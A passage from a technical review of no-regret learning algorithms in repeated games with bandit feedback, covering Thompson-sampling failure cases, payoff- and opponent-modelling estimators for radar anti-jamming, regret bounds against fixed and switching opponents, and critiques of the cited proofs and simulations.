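where $\Delta$ is between 0 and 1, the learner chooses the row and the opponent chooses the column. In the example below, $\Delta = 0.1$, so the learner earns 1 for a match and 0.9 otherwise. There is no noise, but the learner assumes a noise variance of 0.1. Its belief about each entry starts with mean 0 and variance 1. The failure happens in four steps:

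1. The learner starts with an even strategy. After one round, regret matching puts all the probability on the row with the higher draw. Suppose this is row 2.
2. The opponent plays column 1, where row 2 earns 0.9 and row 1 would earn 1.
3. The learner keeps seeing 0.9 for row 2, so its draws for that row settle close to 0.9. It never plays row 1, so its draws for row 1 still come from the starting belief and average 0.
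4. Row 1's running total changes each round by its draw minus row 2's draw, which is about −0.9 on average. The learner returns to row 1 only if this total rises above zero.

The total is a random walk with a strong downward drift. A few lucky early draws can lift it above zero, but the chance of this soon becomes negligible, and with positive probability the total never rises above zero. If it never does, the learner loses $\Delta$ in every remaining round. Li and colleagues ran 200 simulations at each of several settings and found that this failure became less common as $\Delta$ or the assumed noise variance increased. A larger $\Delta$ weakens the drift by making row 2 less attractive, but it also increases the loss in each round when the failure occurs.

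### The failure does not need a clever opponent

Li and colleagues present this as a failure against a best-responding opponent, who plays column 1 because the learner is playing row 2, but after the first round their proof uses only the fact that the opponent keeps playing column 1. A stationary opponent who always plays column 1 or who mixes columns would have the same effect. For example, if the opponent plays column 1 80% of the time, row 2 earns 0.92 on average, row 1 would earn 0.98, and the drift is about −0.92 per round.

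For these settings, Li and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 0.54 that the learner stays in the trap forever, playing row 2 while the opponent plays column 1 from the first round on. This cannot be right, because by symmetry the learner is equally likely to get stuck on row 1 while the opponent plays column 2, and two events that cannot both happen cannot each have probability 0.54. The product they use to calculate the figure has no factor for the first round, so 0.54 makes sense as the probability of staying in the trap once the first round has led the learner into it.

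The missing factor is easy to supply when the opponent always plays column 1. The learner plays row 2 in the first round with probability 0.5, and its draws then favour row 2 with probability 0.78. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.54 gives at least a 21% chance that the learner never plays row 1. Its expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.02 per round, even though the opponent is as simple as possible.

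The failure also depends on the starting belief and the update rule. A starting mean of 0 is pessimistic in a game where every payoff is at least 0.9. If it were 1, row 1's total would drift upwards by 0.1 per round and the learner would eventually try it. Li and colleagues conjecture that TS-RM would still fail with a starting belief and noise model that match how the game was generated. Their proof is also specific to regret matching, because Hedge always gives every action some probability. Over 10,000 rounds with the usual learning rate, Hedge would play row 1 about 65 times even if the estimates for that row never improved, and a few of those plays would correct them.

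### How many draws free the learner

OTS changes the direction of the drift. The draws for row 2 have almost no spread after many rounds, so the largest of them is still close to 0.9. The draws for row 1 have a standard deviation of 1, so the largest of several is much higher than a typical one. The following results show the effect of the number of draws for $\Delta = 0.1$, with all estimates clipped to $[0, 1]$.

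| Draws | Chance that row 1's estimate exceeds 0.9 | Average estimate for row 1 | Drift of row 1's total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.32 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.82 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.995 | +0.095 |

With eight or more draws, the total eventually rises above zero. The learner then plays row 1, sees a reward of 1 against column 1, and no longer has to rely on its starting belief. With five draws, the learner can stay stuck. Row 1 has the higher estimate in most rounds, but the total still drifts downward because clipping limits row 1's advantage to 0.1 in a good round, while its disadvantage in a bad round can reach 0.9.

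In their analysis of the remedy, Li and colleagues show that row 1 is more likely to have the higher estimate when there are more draws, and they conclude that the learner will leave the trap. The table shows that having the higher estimate in a majority of rounds is not enough. The number of draws also has to increase as the gap between the actions shrinks, because the average estimate for row 1 must exceed $1-\Delta$. Li and colleagues' general theorem avoids this difficulty by requiring enough draws for the estimates to be optimistic almost every time.

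### Action modelling: reading a column from a known formula

The radar problem of Liu and colleagues needs no optimism, because a formula with three unknown numbers determines the whole payoff table. The radar sends each pulse as four sub-pulses, each on one of three frequencies, which gives it $3^4 = 81$ actions. The jammer also chooses four frequencies. The quality of each sub-pulse is

$$\frac{P_R}{P_0 + P_J \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{frequencies match}]},$$

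where $P_R$ is the power of the radar's echo, $P_0$ is the background noise, and $P_J$ is the jamming power, which counts only if the jammer chose the same frequency. The quality is capped at a level where detection is already very likely, and the radar's score for a pulse is the average over its sub-pulses. Liu and colleagues convert this score into a cost between 0 and 1, but it works equally well as a reward.

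Once the radar knows the three powers, it can fill in a table of rewards for all 6,561 pairs of frequency choices. It estimates the powers separately from the learning algorithm, using standard signal processing, and Liu and colleagues assume that a few rounds are enough. After each round, their action-modelling estimator (AME) gives Hedge the column of estimated rewards for the action the jammer has just played.

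For example, suppose that a clean sub-pulse has a quality of 4, the cap, and a jammed one has a quality of 1. The radar plays 6, 14, 14 and 22 MHz, and the jammer plays 6, 6, 14 and 14. Two sub-pulses match and are jammed, so the average quality is 2.5 and the reward is 2.5/4 = 0.625. From the same column, the radar can calculate that playing 22 MHz throughout would have earned 1 and that copying the jammer would have earned 0.25. With the importance-weighted estimator, it would have learned the reward of only the action it played, one of 81.

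AME is a payoff-model estimator like OTS, but its estimates are as good for actions the radar has never tried as for those it has, so it cannot get stuck as Thompson sampling does. However, AME requires someone to know the right formula in advance.

Liu and colleagues say that AME is unbiased because the estimates of the three powers are unbiased. This does not quite follow, because the formula divides by some of the powers. If the denominator is really 2 but the radar estimates it as 1 or 3 with equal probability, the average of the resulting ratios is a third too high. The bias is small when the estimates are accurate, since errors of 5% in either direction raise the average ratio by only about 0.25%.

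### Opponent modelling: counting what followed each history

The opponent-modelling estimator (OME) is for a history-dependent opponent, whose distribution $y_t = \pi(h_t)$ depends on the last $k$ rounds. The learner must know $k$ but not the rule $\pi$. It looks up every earlier occasion on which the same history occurred and counts what the opponent did next:

$$\hat y_t(b) = \frac{\text{times } b \text{ followed } h_t}{\text{times } h_t \text{ occurred}}, \qquad \tilde r_t(a) = \sum_b \hat y_t(b)\, \hat f(a,b),$$

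where $\hat f$ is the estimated payoff table. If the history has never occurred before, the learner assumes that all of the opponent's actions are equally likely.

In the matching game with $k = 1$, suppose that both players chose their first action in the last round. This has happened five times before, and the opponent played its first action in four of the five rounds that followed. The opponent's estimated action distribution is therefore (0.8, 0.2), and the learner's two actions have estimated rewards of 0.8 and 0.2.

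The algorithm also keeps a separate strategy for each history and updates only the one just used. In effect, it runs one Hedge learner for each history, each facing a stationary opponent. The algorithm can therefore favour different actions after different histories, which a single strategy cannot do. Keeping separate strategies does not depend on counting, so a learner could also update them with AME, and the proof that Liu and colleagues give for OME would still work.

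Counting makes each estimate less noisy, but Hedge depends on the sum of the estimates, and OME's errors cancel more slowly than AME's because OME reuses the opponent's first action after a given history in every later estimate for that history, while AME uses it once. Over many visits to the same history, the sum of the OME estimates has about twice the variance of the AME sum. A fair comparison also has to account for the learning rate, which the proof sets $\sqrt{|\mathcal H|}$ times higher for OME than for AME, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of possible histories. The rate is higher because each separate strategy gets only a share of the rounds.

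### Is OME unbiased?

Liu and colleagues state that, given everything that has happened so far, the average of $\hat y_t$ is the opponent's true distribution $\pi(h_t)$. This doesn't hold for the uniform guess used for new histories, unless the opponent plays uniformly. If the opponent plays its first action 80% of the time after some history, the guess for that action is 50% on the first visit, and averaging doesn't remove the error.

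This bias does little harm if histories repeat often. Each history is new only once, so first visits add at most one unit of regret per history. In the matching game and the radar game, the guess does not change the strategy, because all of the learner's actions earn the same on average against a uniformly random opponent, and Hedge therefore multiplies all of their weights by the same factor. The bias is more harmful in games where most histories are new. With 81 actions a side and a memory of two rounds, there are $81^4$, or about 43 million, possible histories. A learner whose play varied widely could go a whole game without repeating a history, and so learn nothing.

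The paper's formula and pseudocode also seem to disagree about when the uniform guess applies. The formula counts only earlier rounds, but the pseudocode adds the opponent's latest action to the record before it computes the estimate. Under the pseudocode, every history has at least one observation by the time the learner updates its strategy, so the update never uses the uniform guess, and OME gives the same estimate as AME on a first visit.

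Both readings share a more general problem. Given everything that has happened so far, the frequencies from earlier rounds are fixed, and they match the true probabilities only by luck. Suppose a history has occurred three times and the opponent played its first action each time, although the true probability of that action is 0.8. If the learner counts only earlier rounds, its estimate is 1. If it also counts the current round, its estimate will average (3 + 0.8)/4 = 0.95.

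The proof for OME treats the estimates as unbiased, but the same early observations shape both the learner's strategy and its later estimates. For example, three lucky rounds make the learner favour an action and also keep that action's estimate too high, so the errors can reinforce each other. With the importance-weighted estimator, errors cancel because the learner fixes its strategy before computing the new estimate.

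The proof therefore has a gap, but it can probably be repaired. After $m$ visits to a history, the error in the counts is typically of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the sum of these errors over $m$ visits grows like $\sqrt m$, the same rate as Hedge's regret. Separate strategies updated with AME would avoid the gap if the payoff table is accurate, because each new AME estimate depends only on what the opponent does in that round.

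The counting may be a bigger practical obstacle. In *Radar Anti-Jamming Strategy Learning via Domain-Knowledge Enhanced Online Convex Optimization*, a shorter conference version of the same work, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that real radars have many more frequencies to choose from. The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of sub-pulses, and they say learning the jammer's rule would then require a more efficient method than counting.

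## What the proofs promise against fixed and switching opponents

A stationary opponent turns a repeated game into an ordinary bandit problem. If the opponent plays a fixed distribution $y$, the average reward $f(a,y)$ of each learner action $a$ stays the same from round to round, and the opponent's draws only add noise around that average. Ito and colleagues mention the simplest case, an opponent with a single action, but a learner that observes only its own rewards faces the same kind of problem against any fixed mixture.

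### Faster rates against a fixed opponent

When each action's average reward is fixed, regret can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds instead of its square root. In the matching game with the 80% opponent, the two actions earn 0.8 and 0.2 on average, a gap of $\Delta = 0.6$. Suppose the learner knows the gap but not which action is better. If it tries each action $n$ times and then keeps the one with the higher average, it chooses wrongly with probability at most $e^{-n\Delta^2}$. In a game of 10,000 rounds, 26 tries of each action bring that probability below 1 in 10,000. Trying the worse action 26 times adds 26 × 0.6 = 15.6 to the regret, so the total is about 16. In a game of a million rounds, 39 tries of each action are enough, and the total regret is about 24. Exp3's regret bounds for these two games are 167 and 1,665.

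Each inferior action generally adds about $\ln T/\Delta$ to the regret, where $\Delta$ is the gap between its average payoff and that of the best action. Bandit algorithms such as UCB achieve this order without knowing $\Delta$. This is consistent with Auer and colleagues' lower bound of order $\sqrt{TK}$, because their bound lets the gap shrink as the game gets longer. If two actions differ by only about $1/\sqrt T$, no learner can reliably tell them apart in $T$ rounds.

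A learner that knows the table and sees the opponent's actions can do better still, because it does not have to explore. If it always plays the best reply to how often the opponent has played each action, it plays the wrong action in 1.4 rounds on average, and its expected regret is 0.83 however long the game lasts. But this learner is easy to exploit. An opponent who alternates between two actions holds it to 0.25 per round, while it would earn 0.5 per round by playing either of its own actions every time.

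Hedge is safe against the alternating opponent, but that safety makes it learn more slowly against the stationary one. With the usual learning rate for 10,000 rounds, it moves away from equal weights so slowly that it falls about 59 short of the better action, even with full information. Knowing the table therefore does not by itself give AME a faster rate against a stationary jammer, because the limit comes from Hedge rather than from the estimates.

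### One learner for fixed and arbitrary play

A learner rarely knows in advance which kind of opponent it faces. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, use an algorithm called Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin designed to have the best possible rate in both cases. It uses the same importance-weighted loss estimates as Exp3 but a different update rule. If $G_t(a)$ is the summed estimate for action $a$, the next strategy is

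$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \sum_a x(a)\,G_t(a) + \frac{2}{\eta}\sum_a \sqrt{x(a)} \Big\}.$$

Hedge has the same form, with entropy in place of the square roots. This changes the probability given to actions that have fallen behind. With two actions, Hedge gives the one that trails by $L$ a probability of about $e^{-\eta L}$, while Tsallis-INF gives it about $1/(1+\eta L)^2$, which falls much more slowly as $L$ grows.

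Against a stationary opponent, the worse action trails by about $\Delta t$ after $t$ rounds. The learning rate is $1/(2\sqrt t)$, so the learner plays that action with probability close to $4/(\Delta^2 t)$. In the matching game, this probability is about 1 in 1,000 at round 10,000. The sum of these probabilities over the game is a multiple of $\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays, about as many as a learner needs to rule the action out. Each play adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the regret is of order $\ln T/\Delta$.

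Against arbitrary opponents, the external regret of Tsallis-INF is at most about $4\sqrt{KT}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. This bound lacks the $\sqrt{\ln K}$ factor in Exp3's bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, but its constant is larger, so Exp3's bound is smaller when the learner has fewer than about 3,000 actions. The better reason to prefer Tsallis-INF is that it learns quickly when the opponent is stationary.

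The game results in the 2025 paper concern self-play, where both players run Tsallis-INF and neither faces fixed averages. The regret then has the form $c_1 \log T + \sqrt{c_2 T}$. The second term disappears if the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, but the matching game has no such equilibrium.

An older paper, *Efficient No-regret Multiagent Learning* by Banerjee and Peng (2005), covers "eventually stationary" opponents, who may do anything until some unknown round and then keep one distribution. Their method gives importance-weighted rewards to any of a large class of full-information learners and adds random exploration at a fixed rate $\gamma$. They proved that, with high probability, the learner's average payoff comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply after a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $K \ln K$. Unlike an earlier method by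 Powers and Shoham, theirs doesn't need to know the players' payoff tables or observe the opponents' actions. However, because the learner never stops exploring, the guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to exceed $2\gamma/(\gamma + 1/2)$ in a game with payoffs up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.05$, this limit is a shortfall of about 0.18 per round.

A companion paper, Banerjee and Peng's *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, replaces the average-payoff goal with a stronger one, requiring the strategy itself to converge to a near-best reply. It proves convergence against opponents that eventually become stationary and no regret against arbitrary opponents, but the learner must know its own payoffs and its part of an equilibrium. The convergence theorem does not limit how long the learner takes to recover from what the opponent did before becoming stationary.

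### What seeing the opponent's actions buys

For a learner that has to discover the payoff table, observing the opponent can make the proven bound worse. Li and colleagues bound the external regret of UCB-Hedge and OTS-Hedge by order

$$\sqrt{T\log|A|} + \sqrt{\gamma_T\,\beta\,T}, \qquad \beta = \log(|A|T),$$

where the learner has $|A|$ actions and the opponent $|B|$. The information gain $\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ rewards can reveal about the payoffs. The first term is Hedge's regret with full information, and the second is the cost of learning the table.

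In an unstructured table, a reward for one entry gives no information about any other, and $\gamma_T$ grows like $|A||B|\log T$. A rough count shows how regret depends on the size of the table. On the $n$th visit to an entry, an optimistic estimate is too high by about $1/\sqrt n$, and over $n$ visits these errors add up to about $2\sqrt n$. If the $T$ rounds fall evenly on all $|A||B|$ entries, the total is about $2\sqrt{|A||B|T}$. Exp3 never estimates individual entries, so its bound does not depend on $|B|$.

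The following orders leave out constant factors and logarithms of $T$.

| Learner | What it uses besides its own reward | Order of the bound | With 50 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWE-Hedge (Exp3) | Nothing | $\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert T\log\lvert A\rvert}$ | $14\sqrt T$ |
| OTS-Hedge, unstructured table | Opponent's actions | $\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert\lvert B\rvert T}$ | $50\sqrt T$ |
| OTS-Hedge, three shared parameters | Opponent's actions and the formula | $\sqrt{T\log\lvert A\rvert} + \sqrt{3T}$ | $3.7\sqrt T$ |
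| AME-Hedge | Opponent's actions and the table | $\sqrt{T\log\lvert A\rvert}$ | $2\sqrt T$ |

A learner that sees the opponent's actions can always ignore them and run Exp3, so the extra information cannot worsen the best achievable guarantee. The larger bound comes from these particular algorithms, or from a proof that overcounts their errors. With regret matching, however, the payoff model's bound grows like $\sqrt T$, more slowly than the bound for IWE-RM, which grows like $T^{2/3}$.

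Structure in the payoffs can reverse this order. If a payoff depends linearly on $d$ shared parameters, $\gamma_T$ grows only like $d\log T$, however many actions there are. But over ten million rounds, the omitted logarithms multiply the table-learning term by about 18. With them included and constants still ignored, the bound with three parameters drops below Exp3's only when the learner has a little over 200 actions. For payoffs drawn from a Gaussian process with the common squared-exponential kernel, which gives nearby actions similar payoffs, $\gamma_T$ grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions that describe a pair of actions. With two dimensions and 10,000 rounds, $(\log T)^{d+1}$ is about 780.

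Li and colleagues argue that learners with only bandit feedback suffer from a "curse of multi-player", in which the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of players. Their own bounds support the opposite conclusion for unstructured games. If ten other drivers each choose among five routes, the opponents have about 9.8 million joint actions. This makes the bound for an unstructured payoff model much larger but leaves Exp3's bound unchanged. The payoff model avoids this problem when the payoffs are structured.

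The proof also applies only to some opponents. Li and colleagues average over tables drawn from the learner's starting belief, and they assume that the opponent's next action is independent of the table given the history of play. A stationary or scheduled-switching opponent who chose its distributions without knowing the table meets this condition, but a best-responding opponent does not. For unstructured tables, confidence bounds that hold for every entry and every number of observations at once would probably remove this restriction, but they would add a logarithmic factor.

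A learner that knows the table has a much lower regret bound. Liu and colleagues prove that AME's external regret is at most $2\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)T\ln|A|}$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the estimated table entries. For the radar's 81 actions, 10,000 rounds and accurate entries, the bound is 419, compared with 2,668 for IWE-Hedge.

### Logarithmic regret for playing safe

Even with full information, no learner can keep external regret below order $\sqrt T$ against every opponent. Suppose the opponent in the matching game tosses a coin for each of 10,000 rounds before play starts, then plays the results in order. No learner can expect to earn more than 5,000, but the better single action for that list would have earned about 5,040 on average.

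Two 2026 papers get past this barrier by lowering the benchmark. In the first, Ito and colleagues compare the learner with the best payoff that a single action can guarantee, $\max_a \min_b f(a,b)$, and call the shortfall pure-strategy maximin regret. An example is the game

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the learner chooses the row. The first row guarantees 0.6, and neither player gains by leaving the first row and first column. Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret in such games against any opponent, even though it sees only its own rewards. The opponent can confuse the learner by playing the second column, but every time it does so, the first row earns an extra 0.2, and this surplus pays for the learner's mistakes. If no such equilibrium exists, the regret stays below a constant, because the learner's average reward approaches the equilibrium value of the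 game, which is then strictly higher than the benchmark. In the matching game this is no achievement, since either action alone guarantees 0.

Ito and colleagues also give an algorithm, Maximin-UCB, for learners that see the opponent's actions. It plays the single action with the best worst-case payoff in an optimistic version of the payoff table. Its regret is also logarithmic, with a different game-dependent constant that can be much smaller.

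Seeing the opponent's actions lowers the rate at which Nash regret grows. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves that a learner with observed-action feedback can keep Nash regret below $C\log^2(eT)$ in any finite game, where the constant $C$ depends on the table. If the learner can't see the opponent's actions, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable even in some games with two actions per player. Zhang's algorithm keeps a strategy near its estimate of the equilibrium and adjusts it slightly after each action it observes. If the learner held the estimated equilibrium fixed, the opponent could exploit the same estimation error repeatedly. With the adjustments, an opponent who keeps favouring one column gives the learner a surplus that offsets the loss from estimation error. Ignoring constants, $\log^2(eT)$ is still slightly larger than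 $\sqrt T$ after 10,000 rounds (104 against 100), but much smaller after a million (219 against 1,000).

These results favor security over exploitation. In the matching game, an even split has zero Nash regret from the first round, but its external regret is 3,000 over 10,000 rounds against the 80% opponent.

### Recovering from a switch

Suppose that the opponent in the matching game plays its first action 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time from then on. The learner uses Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1, close to the textbook choice for a 140-round game. If the summed rewards follow their averages, the following happens:

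1. Before the switch, the first action gains 0.6 on the second in each round, so after 50 rounds it leads by 30.
2. Hedge turns this lead into odds of $e^{0.1 \times 30}$, or about 20 to 1, and plays the second action about 5% of the time.
3. After the switch, the lead shrinks by 0.6 per round. It reaches zero after another 50 rounds, and only then does the learner play the better action more than half the time.

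The learner falls about 24 short of the best replies, out of a possible 30, during those 50 rounds and loses about 7 more before it fully adapts. Yet its external regret at round 100 is roughly zero, because it has earned about 50 and playing either action in every round would have earned about the same. A proof about external regret therefore gives no guarantee about this recovery.

Changing Hedge's learning rate does not make parity come sooner, because the rate multiplies both totals equally and they still cross in the same round. Regret matching also reaches parity in that round, since it subtracts the same amount from both totals. Recovery time grows with the number of rounds the opponent spent on the old habit. After 5,000 rounds at 80%, for example, parity would take another 5,000.

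The importance-weighted estimator and an accurate payoff-model estimator are both unbiased, so they give the same average change in the first action's lead, but the individual changes behind that average differ. The possible changes just after the switch are as follows.

| Estimator | Change that helps recovery | Change that delays it | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff model | −1 (80% of rounds) | +1 (20%) | −0.6 | 0.8 |
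| IWE, loss form | −1.05 (76%) | +21 (1%) | −0.6 | 2.2 |
| IWE, plain reward form | −21 (4%) | +1.05 (19%) | −0.6 | 4.1 |

With plain rewards, the learner recovers only when it plays the second action and succeeds. This takes about 26 rounds on average, and a single success cuts the lead from 30 to 9. With the loss form, most steps are small and reduce the lead, but occasional large ones increase it. If the probabilities stayed as they are just after the switch, the lead after 50 rounds would typically differ from its average by about 6 points with the payoff model, 15 with the loss form and 29 with plain rewards.

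So the estimator determines how reliably the learner recovers, and the update rule's memory determines how long recovery takes on average. A payoff model also has to contain the right entries. In the first 50 rounds, the learner plays its second action against the opponent's second action only about twice, so it would rely partly on optimistic estimates if the rewards were noisy.

A strategy-model estimator that counts all the opponent's past actions equally is slower than either, because its predictions lag behind the switch. With Hedge, the lead keeps growing for another 50 rounds, from 30 to about 42, and disappears about 218 rounds after the switch instead of 50. The old behaviour remains in both the estimator's counts and Hedge's sums.

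### Shortening the memory

No learner can follow an opponent that changes often and without a pattern. Against the opponent with the list of coin tosses, a perfect reply earns 1 in each round, but no learner has an expected payoff above 0.5. Guarantees on tracking regret therefore need a limit on the opponent's changes, such as a small number $S$ of stretches during which its distribution stays the same.

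**Restarts** are the simplest remedy. If the learner knows when the switches happen, it can start Hedge afresh each time. External and tracking regret coincide within each stretch, so for stretches of equal length the total with full information is at most

$$S\sqrt{2(T/S)\ln K} = \sqrt{2ST\ln K}.$$

Importance weighting multiplies the bound by $\sqrt K$. Li and colleagues' simulation has ten actions and 1,000 rounds, with a switch every 50. In the same setting but with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 303 with full information and 960 with importance weighting, while the most a learner could lose is 1,000. A learner that does not know the switching times can restart at regular intervals, but it may then do badly throughout any interval that contains a switch. The best bound from this argument grows like $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

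**Sharing weight** removes the need to choose restart times. After each update, the learner takes a small share of every action's probability and divides it equally among all the actions, so no probability becomes too small to recover. With a share of 1% in the matching game, the second action's probability never falls much below 8%. After a switch, the two actions become equally likely in at most about 32 rounds, whether the opponent's old habit lasted 50 rounds or 5,000. Auer and colleagues added this step to Exp3 and called the result Exp3.S. Its tracking regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT\ln(KT)}$ if the learner knows $S$ in advance. With full information, the factor $K$ inside the root disappears.

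**Discounting** shrinks the old sums by a fixed percentage each round. At 2% per round, the lead in the example cannot exceed 0.6/0.02 = 30, and it takes at most 34 rounds to erase, which is how long the old sums take to shrink by half. Discounted bandit algorithms have guarantees of order $\sqrt{ST}$, up to logarithms, when the discount is tuned to the number of switches.

Both forms of forgetting increase losses against an opponent who never switches. In the example, sharing would lose about 0.046 per round and discounting about 0.028, or 460 and 280 over 10,000 rounds, while plain Hedge with the same learning rate would lose about 7 in total. The bounds therefore require a share or discount that depends on the number of switches.

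A recent algorithm removes the need to know that number. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, study games in which the players move between states, each with its own payoffs, and the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. Their algorithm restarts itself when it detects signs of change. Over $N$ episodes its regret is of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt N + (CN)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LN}\big\},$$

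up to logarithms, where $L$ is the number of times the opponent switches policy and $C$ measures how much its policies vary. In a million episodes, the second expression beats the worst-case rate of $N^{2/3}$ if there are fewer than about 100 switches.

The benchmark is the payoff the learner could guarantee if the opponent had to choose among the policies it actually used, so this is not a bound on tracking regret. If the opponent in the matching game has played the same action at both 80% and 20%, the learner can guarantee only 0.5 per round, while the best reply to each policy earns 0.8. One switch is enough to reduce the benchmark to the ordinary equilibrium value.

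### When the payoff table changes

A payoff model keeps its advantage after a switch only if the payoff table stays the same. Suppose the payoffs in the matching game reverse after 50 rounds, so that a match earns 0 and a mismatch earns 1, while the opponent keeps playing its first action 80% of the time. For an importance-weighted learner, this is the same as the earlier switch, and it again takes 50 rounds to reach parity.

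A payoff-model learner does worse. By then it has observed about 31 matches on the first action, all of which paid 1. If it averages old and new rewards equally, its estimate for that entry stays above one half until it has observed about 31 failures. Until then, it keeps crediting the first action with rewards it no longer pays, so that action's lead grows when it should shrink. To recover, the learner has to forget old payoffs as well as old sums.

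*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies changing payoff tables and measures instability by the total movement of the equilibria and the variation in the tables. Reversing the matching game once changes the table but leaves the equilibrium at an even split. If only the opponent's behaviour changes, all the paper's measures are zero. Its algorithm assumes that each player learns the expected payoff of every action after each round, so the guarantees do not carry over to bandit feedback. Even with that information, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against the best action in each round when the tables change without limit.

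### Rule-following opponents and the number of histories

For history-dependent opponents, Liu and colleagues limit the number of situations instead of the number of switches. Their opponent-modelling learner keeps a separate strategy for each history, and adding up the regret over all histories gives a bound on tracking regret:

$$\text{Tracking}_T \le 2\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)\,T\,|\mathcal H|\ln|A|},$$

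where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of possible histories. Apart from the gap in the proof over OME's bias, this is a stronger kind of promise than AME's, because the benchmark changes with the jammer's behaviour.

The bound is only informative when it is below $T$, the most the radar could lose with costs between 0 and 1. This requires

$$T > 4(1+\sigma^2)\,|\mathcal H|\ln|A|.$$

In the radar problem, two rounds of both sides' actions allow 43 million histories. With that many histories and accurate table entries, the bound guarantees nothing until roughly 760 million rounds have passed, which is nearly nine days of continuous transmission at the simulated radar's rate of 1,000 pulses per second.

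Both rule-following jammers that Liu and colleagues simulate react only to the radar's last two pulses. A learner designed around this could use $81^2 = 6{,}561$ histories, and its bound would become informative after about 115,000 rounds, or just under two minutes. The bound would still be 81 times as large as AME's, with no benefit in return if the jammer is stationary.

The bound improves further if the learner knows more about the jammer's rule. One of the jammers copies the frequencies in the first and third positions of the last two pulses, so only four frequencies matter, which gives $3^4 = 81$ relevant histories. If the learner knew which four, the bound would fall below the trivial one after about 1,400 rounds. In the simulations, OME needs only about 1,200 rounds against this jammer to reach a consistently good signal. The bound covers every history that could occur, while a radar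 that has begun to favour a few frequency patterns encounters only a small fraction of them.

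## Simulations against an opponent who never changes

Against an opponent who plays a fixed mix of actions, the same action is best in every round, so a simulation mainly measures how quickly a learner finds it. Both central studies ran this test. Li and colleagues used payoff tables with no pattern to exploit, while Liu and colleagues used a table that follows a known formula.

### Random payoff tables

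Li and colleagues drew every payoff at random between −1 and 1 and added normal noise with a variance of 0.1 to each reward. Both players had the same number of actions, from 5 to 100. The opponent drew all its actions from one randomly generated distribution. Each game lasted ten million rounds, and the results are averages over 100 runs for each number of actions.

They report the results only as curves of average regret. They conclude that OTS learners exploit this opponent significantly better than importance-weighted learners do. They do not discuss how OTS compares with UCB here, or Hedge with regret matching, although they say OTS-RM performed best in all their experiments. In self-play, where both players use the same algorithm, OTS learners converged faster than UCB learners, and average regret fell earlier with regret matching than with Hedge.

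The set-up limits how large the differences can be. Each player has 50 actions, and the opponent spreads its play over many columns, so good and bad payoffs largely cancel within each row. The best action earns about 0.2 per round on average, and a random action earns about 0. A learner that learned nothing would therefore have an average regret of about 0.2.

This matters for the paper's main claim of a more than tenfold reduction in rounds. Part of the evidence is a chart of how many rounds each learner needs to reach an average regret of 0.1 in a 50-by-50 game. Li and colleagues do not say which opponent the learners faced in it. Against a fixed mix, a learner with an average regret of 0.1 would be performing only halfway between random play and the best action.

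IWE-RM has an extra handicap in this test because it never stops exploring. At the constant rate used in its proof, it would play at random in about 5% of rounds, so its average regret could not fall below about 0.01, however long the game lasted.

### Larger tables

In another test, Li and colleagues varied the number of actions per player from 2 to 100 and measured average regret after ten million rounds. When both players have $K$ actions, their bounds predict that average regret grows like $\sqrt K$ for IWE-Hedge and like $K$ for OTS-Hedge. They report that the measured growth matched these predictions almost exactly.

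Going from 2 to 100 actions therefore multiplies IWE-Hedge's regret by about 7 and OTS-Hedge's by 50. If OTS-Hedge had 20 times less regret with two actions, it would have only 2.8 times less with 100, and the advantage would disappear at 800. This suggests that the worse bound for unstructured tables reflects regret actually incurred in learning every entry, and not just a loose proof. IWE-Hedge's increase matches the prediction only when a logarithmic factor is left out. With that factor included, Exp3's bound rises 18-fold over this range.

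Li and colleagues do not name the opponent in this test either. They give IWE-Hedge's bound in terms of the sum of both players' action counts, which would make sense if they were measuring both players' regret in self-play. Their remark that the gap between the learners narrows in larger games is also about self-play.

The narrowing could be weaker against a fixed opponent. Once the learner settles on one action, nearly all its rounds fall on the $K$ entries in that row instead of spreading over all $K^2$. The rough count used earlier for the regret from optimistic estimates then gives about $2\sqrt{KT}$, which grows with $K$ at the same rate as IWE-Hedge's regret. The fixed-opponent curves cover six table sizes, but without numbers they do not show whether the narrowing is weaker.

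### A jammer with three patterns

Liu and colleagues' fixed jammer transmits on 6, 6, 14 and 14 MHz in 20% of rounds, on 6 MHz throughout in another 40%, and on 14 MHz throughout in the remaining 40%. It never uses 22 MHz, so the radar's best action is to send all four sub-pulses on that frequency.

They ran 1,000 trials and recorded how many rounds each learner needed before its average signal stayed at 3 decibels (dB) or more. At 3 dB, the radar's echo is twice as strong as the noise and jamming combined. They tested Exp3 and a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network to predict each action's long-run value. The times below assume the simulated radar's rate of 1,000 pulses per second.

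| Learner | Rounds to hold 3 dB | Time | Average regret at round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OME | 8 | 0.008 seconds | Below 0.001 |
| AME | 1,500 | 1.5 seconds | About 0.1 |
| Exp3 | 9,000 | 9 seconds | About 0.7 |
| DQN | 40,000 | 40 seconds | About 0.7 |

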